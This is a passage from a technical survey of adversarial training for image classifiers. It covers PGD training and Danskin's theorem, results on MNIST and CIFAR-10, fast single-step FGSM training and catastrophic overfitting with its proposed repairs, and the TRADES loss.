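The experiment cannot rule out a narrow, isolated peak with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues conceded this, but argued that such a peak would also be hard to find with any other attack that uses only gradients. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power. Peaks of similar height can also differ in whether they change the network's answer, so the starting point can affect whether an attack succeeds. On their MNIST network, running 40-step PGD from 20 starting points instead of one lowered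 accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

### Danskin's theorem

To train the network, one needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A change in the weights affects φ in two ways. It changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, and it may also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem says that the second effect can be ignored if the loss is smooth in the weights and there is a single worst perturbation δ*:

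∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Because δ* is already the attacker's best choice, adjusting it slightly after a tiny change in the weights gains the attacker almost nothing.

For logistic regression, the shortcut gives the correct gradient. The loss under attack was ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), and its gradient with respect to w is ζ′ · (ε·sign(w) − yx), where ζ′ is the slope of ζ at that point. The shortcut treats the attacked input x − εy·sign(w) as a constant and computes the ordinary gradient, −yζ′ · (x − εy·sign(w)). Since y² = 1, this is also ζ′ · (ε·sign(w) − yx).

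The two agree as long as no weight is exactly zero. If a weight is zero, every change to its pixel does equal damage, so there are many worst perturbations. Danskin's theorem then gives only the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

φ′(θ, h) = max over worst δ of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

In other words, the perturbation whose loss rises fastest sets the rate.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations would lower the worst-case loss φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. For illustration, suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of 0.01 against the first gradient changes the weights by (−0.01, −0.02). This lowers the loss at the first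 perturbation by 0.05 but raises it at the second by 0.03, so the worst-case loss goes up. A smaller step would also raise it, but by less. Lowering only the first weight would have reduced both losses.

The original proof showed that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference fails where φ has a kink, which ties between perturbations can produce.

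Two other assumptions fail in real networks. The first is that the loss is smooth. Most networks use max-pooling and ReLU units, and both put kinks in the loss. A ReLU, for example, outputs zero for any negative input. Mądry and colleagues argued that these kinks make up such a tiny share of all possible points that training will practically never land on one.

The second is that the attack finds the true maximum, whereas PGD finds only a local peak. They argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but the loss may rise at another example within the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the attack ends far from the maximum, and that in practice people usually stop the attack early.

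The main reason to trust the shortcut is that it works in training. Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses several adversarial examples to estimate the steepest descent direction, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

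### Training recipes and results on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network on PGD attacks with 40 steps of 0.01. These steps could add up to 0.4, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the 0.3 limit. With ordinary training, their network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% of digits perturbed with FGSM. The table shows the PGD-trained network's results.

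| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD, built on a separately trained copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7% |

On MNIST, PGD training raised clean error from 0.8% to 1.2%, or about 40 more errors on the 10,000 test digits. The PGD-trained network withstood perturbations that made the ordinary network fail almost completely.

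Mądry and colleagues also tried PGD with a loss from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0%, compared with 93.2% under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss and the same number of steps.

Only 3 of the 32 filters in the network's first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Each filter therefore computed ReLU(αx − β) for every pixel x, which is zero until the pixel is bright enough and then rises. If α is 1 and β is 0.35, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the filter's output stays at zero.

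This resembles the rounding of pixels to 0 or 1 that Tramèr and colleagues found very effective on MNIST. However, when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so the later layers evidently matter too. For instance, the output layer of the PGD-trained network required stronger evidence to predict some digits than others, perhaps because those digits are easier to attack.

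### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks (ResNets), one simple and one wide. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The wide network had ten times as many filters in most layers (160, 320 and 640). They also randomly cropped and flipped the training images. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent after ordinary training, FGSM training and 7-step PGD training, with ε = 8 throughout.

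| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy against 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but it also raised clean error from 4.8% to 12.7%. Clean accuracy fell far more than on MNIST, and the robustness gained was much weaker, since the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

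Without access to the weights, the strongest attacks used examples from another PGD-trained network. Seven-step PGD examples from the simple PGD-trained network reduced the wide one's accuracy to 72.1%. These examples were weaker than those from an exact copy of the wide network but much stronger than those from normally trained networks. Examples from FGSM-trained networks were no more effective than those from normally trained ones.

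### FGSM training at the same budget

The FGSM-trained networks did no better against PGD than the ordinary ones. Both the simple and the wide FGSM-trained networks got every PGD image wrong, yet they scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking. Mądry and colleagues also tested them with the attack with a random first step that had exposed the masked gradients of the ImageNet networks. Accuracy under this attack was 90.4% for the simple network and 95.0% for the wide one, so a tester relying on it would have judged both very robust.

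PGD examples built on one wide FGSM-trained network also reduced the accuracy of a separately trained copy to 0.0%, while examples built on an ordinary wide network left it at 56.5%. This suggests that the two FGSM-trained networks had learned a similar flaw.

FGSM training worked better with a smaller ε. The loss is then often close to linear across the allowed perturbation range, so a single step lands near the examples that PGD would find. The same was true on MNIST, which is one reason researchers later kept trying to make single-step training work.

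### Network size

Robust classification needs a larger network because it requires a more complex decision boundary. For example, a straight line might separate a few points of two classes on a sheet of paper. If a square around each point represents the changes that an attacker may make, some squares will cross the line, and a boundary that goes around all of them has to bend. A network that can learn only simple boundaries will misclassify some attacked inputs however long it trains.

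Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a very small network that had 2 filters in its first convolutional layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in its fully connected layer. They then doubled all three numbers repeatedly. The network in the main experiment has 16 times as many filters or units in each of these layers.

Small networks trained with PGD always predicted the same digit, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. This is a natural place for training to get stuck, because changing the image can't affect a constant output. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, with or without an attack. A small network that distinguishes between digits can have a higher loss if the attack makes it assign a high probability to the wrong digit.

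Larger networks had lower loss on attacked training images, but on CIFAR-10 greater width improved clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 points for the wide one. Against 20-step PGD, the wide network was only 2.1 points more accurate than the simple one.

Widening ordinarily trained networks also raised their accuracy against the single-step FGSM attack from 27.5% to 32.7%, but it barely helped against PGD.

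### Perturbations larger than the training budget

The PGD-trained networks were at least as accurate against attacks with smaller budgets as they were at the training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply at larger budgets, possibly because the thresholds in the filters described above can block changes of 0.3 and still let through changes of 0.4.

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, used 200-step PGD to measure how accuracy falls when the attack's ε exceeds the one used in training. An MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 was 91% accurate at 0.3 and 15% accurate at 0.4. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 declined more gradually, from 53% at 8/255 to 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255.

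On MNIST, the training loss stopped falling once ε exceeded about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimiser or attack settings made little difference. Shaeiri and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network already trained at a smaller ε and training it for five more epochs at the larger one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | Attacked at the original ε | Attacked at a larger ε |
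|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98 | 91 | 15 (at 0.4) |
| MNIST, 0.3, then 0.4 | 98 | 94 | 90 (at 0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 (at 16/255) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 (at 16/255) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 (at 16/255) |

The larger budget did not measurably reduce clean accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy fell by 12 points at 16/255 and by 54 points at 32/255. Plain training at ε = 0.4 on MNIST therefore failed at least partly because training had trouble getting started, and a network of the same size could do much better from a good starting point. The same may be true of some of the small networks that collapsed in Mądry's experiments, though nobody tested this here.

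Results at very large budgets need some caution. Shaeiri and colleagues found that training appeared to succeed on MNIST even at ε = 0.5 or more. At that size, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so if accuracy under attack is well above chance, PGD has failed to find perturbations that exist.

The MNIST network's robustness to L2 perturbations is also uncertain. Mądry and colleagues reported that it kept good accuracy against PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5, a change large enough to confuse people. This result probably overstates the network's robustness, because a thresholding filter has zero gradient below its threshold, which gives PGD no indication of which dark pixels to brighten.

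### Later attacks on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks in two public competitions, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They published the training code but at first kept the weights of the target networks secret, so attackers had to build their adversarial examples on other networks. The best of these attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76% on MNIST and 63.39% on CIFAR-10. In late 2017 the group released the weights and began to rank white-box attacks.

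*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Some, for example, processed the image with a step that has no usable gradient, and others added randomness. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

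The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, in line with the original results. The other defence, which trained on single-step examples and on iterated examples from an earlier network, kept 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for Mądry's method at the same ε. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet and that training on L-infinity perturbations alone gave only limited robustness to other kinds of perturbation.

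Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released networks. These were trained with the same recipes as the networks in the original tables but in separate runs, so their scores differ slightly.

| Network and attack | Date | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| MNIST, AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% |
| MNIST, best attack in the challenge | August 2021 | 88.00% |
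| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD with 10 restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10, best attack in the challenge by then | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

Nearly four years of attempts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy under attack by 1.6 points and the CIFAR-10 network's by 3 points. More than half of the CIFAR-10 drop came from restarting PGD ten times. Mądry's conjecture about gradient-based attacks therefore held well for these two networks.

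On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.56% by itself, while the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack each left it at 90.57%. This suggests mild gradient masking, which is consistent with the thresholding filters. On CIFAR-10, the stronger version of PGD reduced accuracy more than Square Attack did, as is usual, to 44.28% compared with 53.10%.

RobustBench still lists the CIFAR-10 network, although larger networks trained on far more images have since reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

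## Fast adversarial training with one gradient step

PGD training with k steps computes k gradients to build each attacked batch and one more to update the weights, so every update takes k + 1 forward and backward passes through the network. FGSM training takes two passes and ordinary training takes one. Training with 7-step PGD should therefore take eight times as long as ordinary training and four times as long as FGSM training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed both methods on one graphics card with the same 18-layer ResNet. An epoch, or one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, took 104.94 seconds with 7-step PGD and 25.36 seconds with FGSM, a ratio of 4.1.

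The computation saved by using one gradient step is of little use if the trained network fails against PGD, as the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues found that a small change to FGSM usually prevents this failure at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### FGSM with a random start

Their attack first moves each pixel by a random amount δ₀ between −ε and ε, then takes one gradient step of size α and clips the total change to the budget:

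δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

Wong and colleagues compared this with the more restricted random step of Tramèr and colleagues by training ten networks each way on MNIST with ε = 0.3. Under PGD, networks trained with the older version averaged 34.58% accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. Those trained with the new version averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

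They also computed exact robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 using integer programming, which can prove that no perturbation within the budget fools a small network. Robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training, so masked gradients can't explain the result at that budget.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, in percent. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

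| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' results table, the PGD-trained network was 4.6 percentage points more accurate under attack than the best FGSM-trained network, but 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. They nevertheless describe FGSM training as just as effective as PGD training.

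Most of the speedup came from changes other than the switch to FGSM. The original PGD recipe of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours, while FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes on the same hardware. But 7-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes once Wong and colleagues gave it the same smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut training from 205 epochs to 10. With these changes in place, FGSM was only 2.8 times faster than PGD.

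On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 took 12.1 hours with FGSM and 52.2 hours with "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation and repeats every batch several times. The free method took 38.8 hours when it used half-precision arithmetic, as the FGSM run did. Robust accuracy was about the same, at 43.4% with FGSM against 43.3% with the free method for ε = 2/255, and 30.2% against 31.1% for ε = 4/255. Clean accuracy was lower with FGSM, at 60.9% against 64.4% for ε = 2/255 and 55.5% against 60.4% for ε = 4/255.

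Later tests with AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 result by about three points, a typical drop for an adversarially trained network. RobustBench lists the published model at 43.21%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured 42.80% for networks they trained themselves in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports 42.80%, with a clean accuracy of 83.69%.

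### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. After many epochs of successful training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero while accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run, an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which would look like an improvement to anyone measuring only FGSM accuracy.

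In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Clean accuracy rose because, once FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, the network is in effect training on clean images. Accuracy against 3-step PGD, a weak iterated attack, was also misleading because it rose to 86% after the collapse.

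There was some warning before the collapse. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 when their directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.79 to 0.32. The images that the network had classified by the narrowest margins became vulnerable first.

#### How the loss surface bends

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays the same throughout the budget, that is, if the loss is locally linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a clean image x and the gradient at a randomly shifted image x + η:

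E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Gradient alignment was 0.95 before the collapse and 0.05 an epoch later. It is also high in a freshly initialised network (0.85 in the ResNet tested), which explains why FGSM training works at first.

A made-up example shows how FGSM can fail where PGD succeeds. Let t be the distance moved in the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255, and suppose that the loss along this path is 0.5 + 0.8t − 0.1t². The clean image has a loss of 0.5. FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves directly to t = 8, where the loss is 0.5 + 6.4 − 6.4 = 0.5, so the attack does not increase the loss. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the maximum at t = 4, where the loss is 2.1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of only 12%.

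Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the end of the gradient step but does not train the network on points between the clean input and that endpoint. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, whose accuracy dropped sharply against FGSM with a step of 2/255 but stayed high with a step of 6/255. Wong and colleagues had similarly noticed that PGD perturbations often ended well inside the budget against a collapsed network, but usually ended near the edge of the budget against a robust one.

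In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) counted "abnormal" adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the network they were built to attack. Training on these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which in turn produces more of them. In the thesis's run of random-start FGSM training at ε = 16/255, the collapse came at epoch 9.

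To show why ordinary training does not repair the damage, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Because the training loss is almost the same at both ends, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

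The collapse does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

#### Why a larger budget brings it on sooner

Let g be the gradient at the clean image, ‖g‖₁ the sum of its absolute values, and c the rate at which the slope falls along the FGSM direction. The loss at the FGSM point is then approximately

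L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − ½cε²

The gain from the gradient g grows in proportion to ε, while the reduction from curvature grows with ε². The two cancel, and FGSM becomes useless, when the curvature c reaches 2‖g‖₁/ε. For the same gradient, a network therefore needs only half as much curvature to defeat the attack at ε = 16/255 as at 8/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. With a random start, it worked up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Even 2-step PGD training became unreliable at 16/255, where robust accuracy averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

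There is still some disagreement about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it trains the network on perturbations from the whole budget, whereas plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations with every pixel pushed to exactly ±ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the size of the perturbations did not matter.

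They argued that the random start helps because clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average. With a step of 10/255, the perturbation is typically as long as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping). A later fix uses much longer perturbations, so shortness can't be the full explanation.

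### Repairs and what they cost

Early stopping is the simplest fix. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against the attack dropped. This made plain FGSM training work, but the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 71.1%, about 11 points below that of PGD training.

#### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty called GradAlign to the training loss. The penalty is one minus the gradient alignment, multiplied by a chosen weight. It keeps the loss surface close to linear, so a single step remains a good attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over five runs without early stopping. The same network reached 94.0% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

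| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| 2-step PGD | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| 10-step PGD | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

At 8/255, GradAlign had 2.5 points higher robust accuracy than the random start and 3.3 points lower clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was close to that of 10-step PGD training. The higher clean accuracy of the collapsed networks is not an advantage, because they had stopped learning to resist attacks.

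GradAlign also makes training about three times as slow as FGSM alone because it differentiates a gradient. Two-step PGD needs three passes per update and did slightly better on both measures at 8/255, so GradAlign is worth the extra training time mainly at larger perturbation budgets.

#### Stronger noise

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treated the random start as data augmentation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise η of up to twice the budget and then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image, without clipping the total:

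x_adv = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), with each value of η between −2ε and 2ε

A pixel can move by as much as 3ε, so these perturbations are larger than those of plain FGSM, yet training did not collapse. The noise is essential, since increasing only the gradient step led to collapse, and a step of 1.5ε with noise of size ε gave zero robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth, much as GradAlign does, but with a third of the computation.

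Random noise reduces clean accuracy far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM had about the same clean accuracy as GradAlign and matched or exceeded its robust accuracy. N-FGSM was still less robust than 10-step PGD training, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew.

On ImageNet at 4/255, N-FGSM had lower clean accuracy than FGSM with a random start (47.6% versus 50.8%) but higher accuracy under PGD (26.3% versus 25.1%).

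Results on ImageNet at 6/255 conflict. In de Jorge's experiments, the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08%, while the random-start version kept 16.5%. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM kept 20.6% and the random-start version collapsed to 0.1%. The outcome at this perturbation size probably depends on chance or on details of the training schedule, and training on ImageNet takes too much compute to repeat many times.

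#### Curvature penalties

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, penalised the bending directly. They added a multiple of this term to the loss on FGSM examples:

R = ‖ ∇ₓ L(x + εp) − ∇ₓ L(x) ‖₂, where p = sign(∇ₓ L(x))

The term is zero when the gradient is the same at both ends of the FGSM step. GradAlign compares only the directions of two gradients and uses a random second point, whereas R also depends on the gradients' lengths and measures the change along the attack direction. In their runs without the penalty, curvature rose sharply just as accuracy against PGD dropped. The final network reached 9.1% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 44.4% after PGD training.

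With the penalty, FGSM training did better than PGD training on CIFAR-10 under the attacks tested. Clean accuracy fell gradually as the training budget rose from 8/255 to 10/255. Fifty epochs took 106 minutes, against 214 minutes for 20-step PGD. This time difference is much smaller than the number of passes alone would suggest, because differentiating a gradient takes longer than an ordinary pass.

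#### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Lin's thesis proposes two more fixes. One penalises abnormal adversarial examples, and the other perturbs the weights during training to break up "pseudo-robust shortcuts", features that defeat the training attack without giving real robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a related explanation, comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern.

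Lin also argues that catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting, the slower decline in robust test accuracy late in training, both come from memorising particular training patterns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had treated them as separate problems because GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting even over 200 epochs but did not stop robust overfitting.

Teymourian and colleagues vary the step size. Their method, SORA, estimates the curvature of the loss surface from two gradients that training already computes, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA then sets the largest step allowed for the next batch, taking shorter steps where the surface is more curved, and draws a random step below this limit for every pixel value.

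On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest step almost throughout. Its benefit is clearer on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures. Many earlier single-step methods lost much of their robustness there with their published settings. Some, such as ELLE and MultiGrad, stayed robust but needed much more computation or memory. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255. The last two columns cover ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet.

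| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

A fix that works on CIFAR-10 can evidently fail on other images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the methods that had lost robustness but found none that worked on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. SORA scored 45.6% on PathMNIST against 10-step PGD, ten points higher than against AutoAttack. This large gap suggests its gradients are still somewhat misleading on that dataset.

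Pan's fix uses a running average of the weights, which stayed robust when the current weights lost their robustness. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy against 10-step PGD on held-out images. If this accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average and continues training.

The reset did not work with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too. Pan therefore combined it with a loss that fits clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with the reset, compared with 42.80% for FGSM with a random start. Much of that gain must come from the new loss, because the reset only matters in runs that would otherwise fail. Each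 update needs three forward passes, one more than FGSM training.

### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

The collapse is less of a danger when training starts from robust weights. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) starts from a Swin transformer, an attention-based image classifier, that others had trained to resist attacks. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned it on new datasets with either FGSM or 7-step PGD and tested the results with 10-step PGD.

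FGSM training took about a quarter as long as PGD training. Averaged over the datasets, its robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower at ε = 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher.

Their timings also show that the attack takes up most of the training time. On Caltech256, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network took 2.26 hours and PGD fine-tuning took 13.50 hours. Training only the final layer took 0.71 hours normally but 11.98 hours with PGD. Ordinary training of the final layer needs no backward pass through the rest of the network, whereas an attack always requires backpropagation to the pixels.

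On Caltech256 at 8/255, neither GradAlign nor a random start improved on plain FGSM, which reached a robust accuracy of 53.7% averaged over four ways of fine-tuning. GradAlign reached the same accuracy but took 51% longer, and a random start gave 53.3%.

At 16/255, FGSM fine-tuning of the whole network collapsed, and its best robust accuracy was 10 points below PGD's. Training only the last layer remained stable up to 32/255, probably because so few weights could change. But FGSM was a weaker attack at that size, and the network trained on it was about half as robust as the PGD-trained one.

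Zhao and Bagchi report each run's best robust accuracy over 40 epochs. This measure can hide a late collapse, but they found no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. A convolutional ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch at 8/255 did collapse. They attribute the stability to the robust starting weights, but their evidence comes from a transformer, and convolutional networks may behave differently.

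## TRADES, more data and larger networks on CIFAR-10

Mądry's wide network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In 2024, a network with a clean accuracy of about 93.7% reached 75.28% under the same attack. Clean and robust accuracy both rose between 2017 and 2024, mainly because researchers trained larger networks on far more images. Changes to the loss function helped less, and mostly raised one kind of accuracy while lowering the other.

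### The TRADES loss

A network can get an attacked image wrong because it already misclassified the clean one. It can also classify the clean image correctly but change its answer somewhere within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called the share of images with this second problem the boundary error, which gives

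robust error = clean error + boundary error

For Mądry's wide network under 20-step PGD, the clean error was 12.7% and the boundary error 41.5%, so the robust error was 54.2%.

PGD training lowers the loss on attacked images without separating the two parts. Zhang and colleagues gave each part its own term in a loss that they named TRADES:

Loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

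Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is small when the network gives nearly the same probabilities to the clean and attacked images, whether or not the predicted class is correct. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. PGD searches for the δ that makes the two outputs differ most. It starts from a very slightly shifted image because the gradient of the second term is zero at the clean image.

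A made-up example with two classes shows what β does. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 99% on a clean image and 20% on the attacked one. Network B gives it 70% and 60%. Before weighting, the two terms of the loss are 0.01 and 1.60 for A, and 0.36 and 0.63 for B. With β = 0.1, A has the lower total (0.17 against 0.42), so training favours A despite its low confidence under attack. With β = 6, B has the lower total (4.15 against 9.58).

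Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD. The table gives the results for five of those values, in percent.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 31.1 |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

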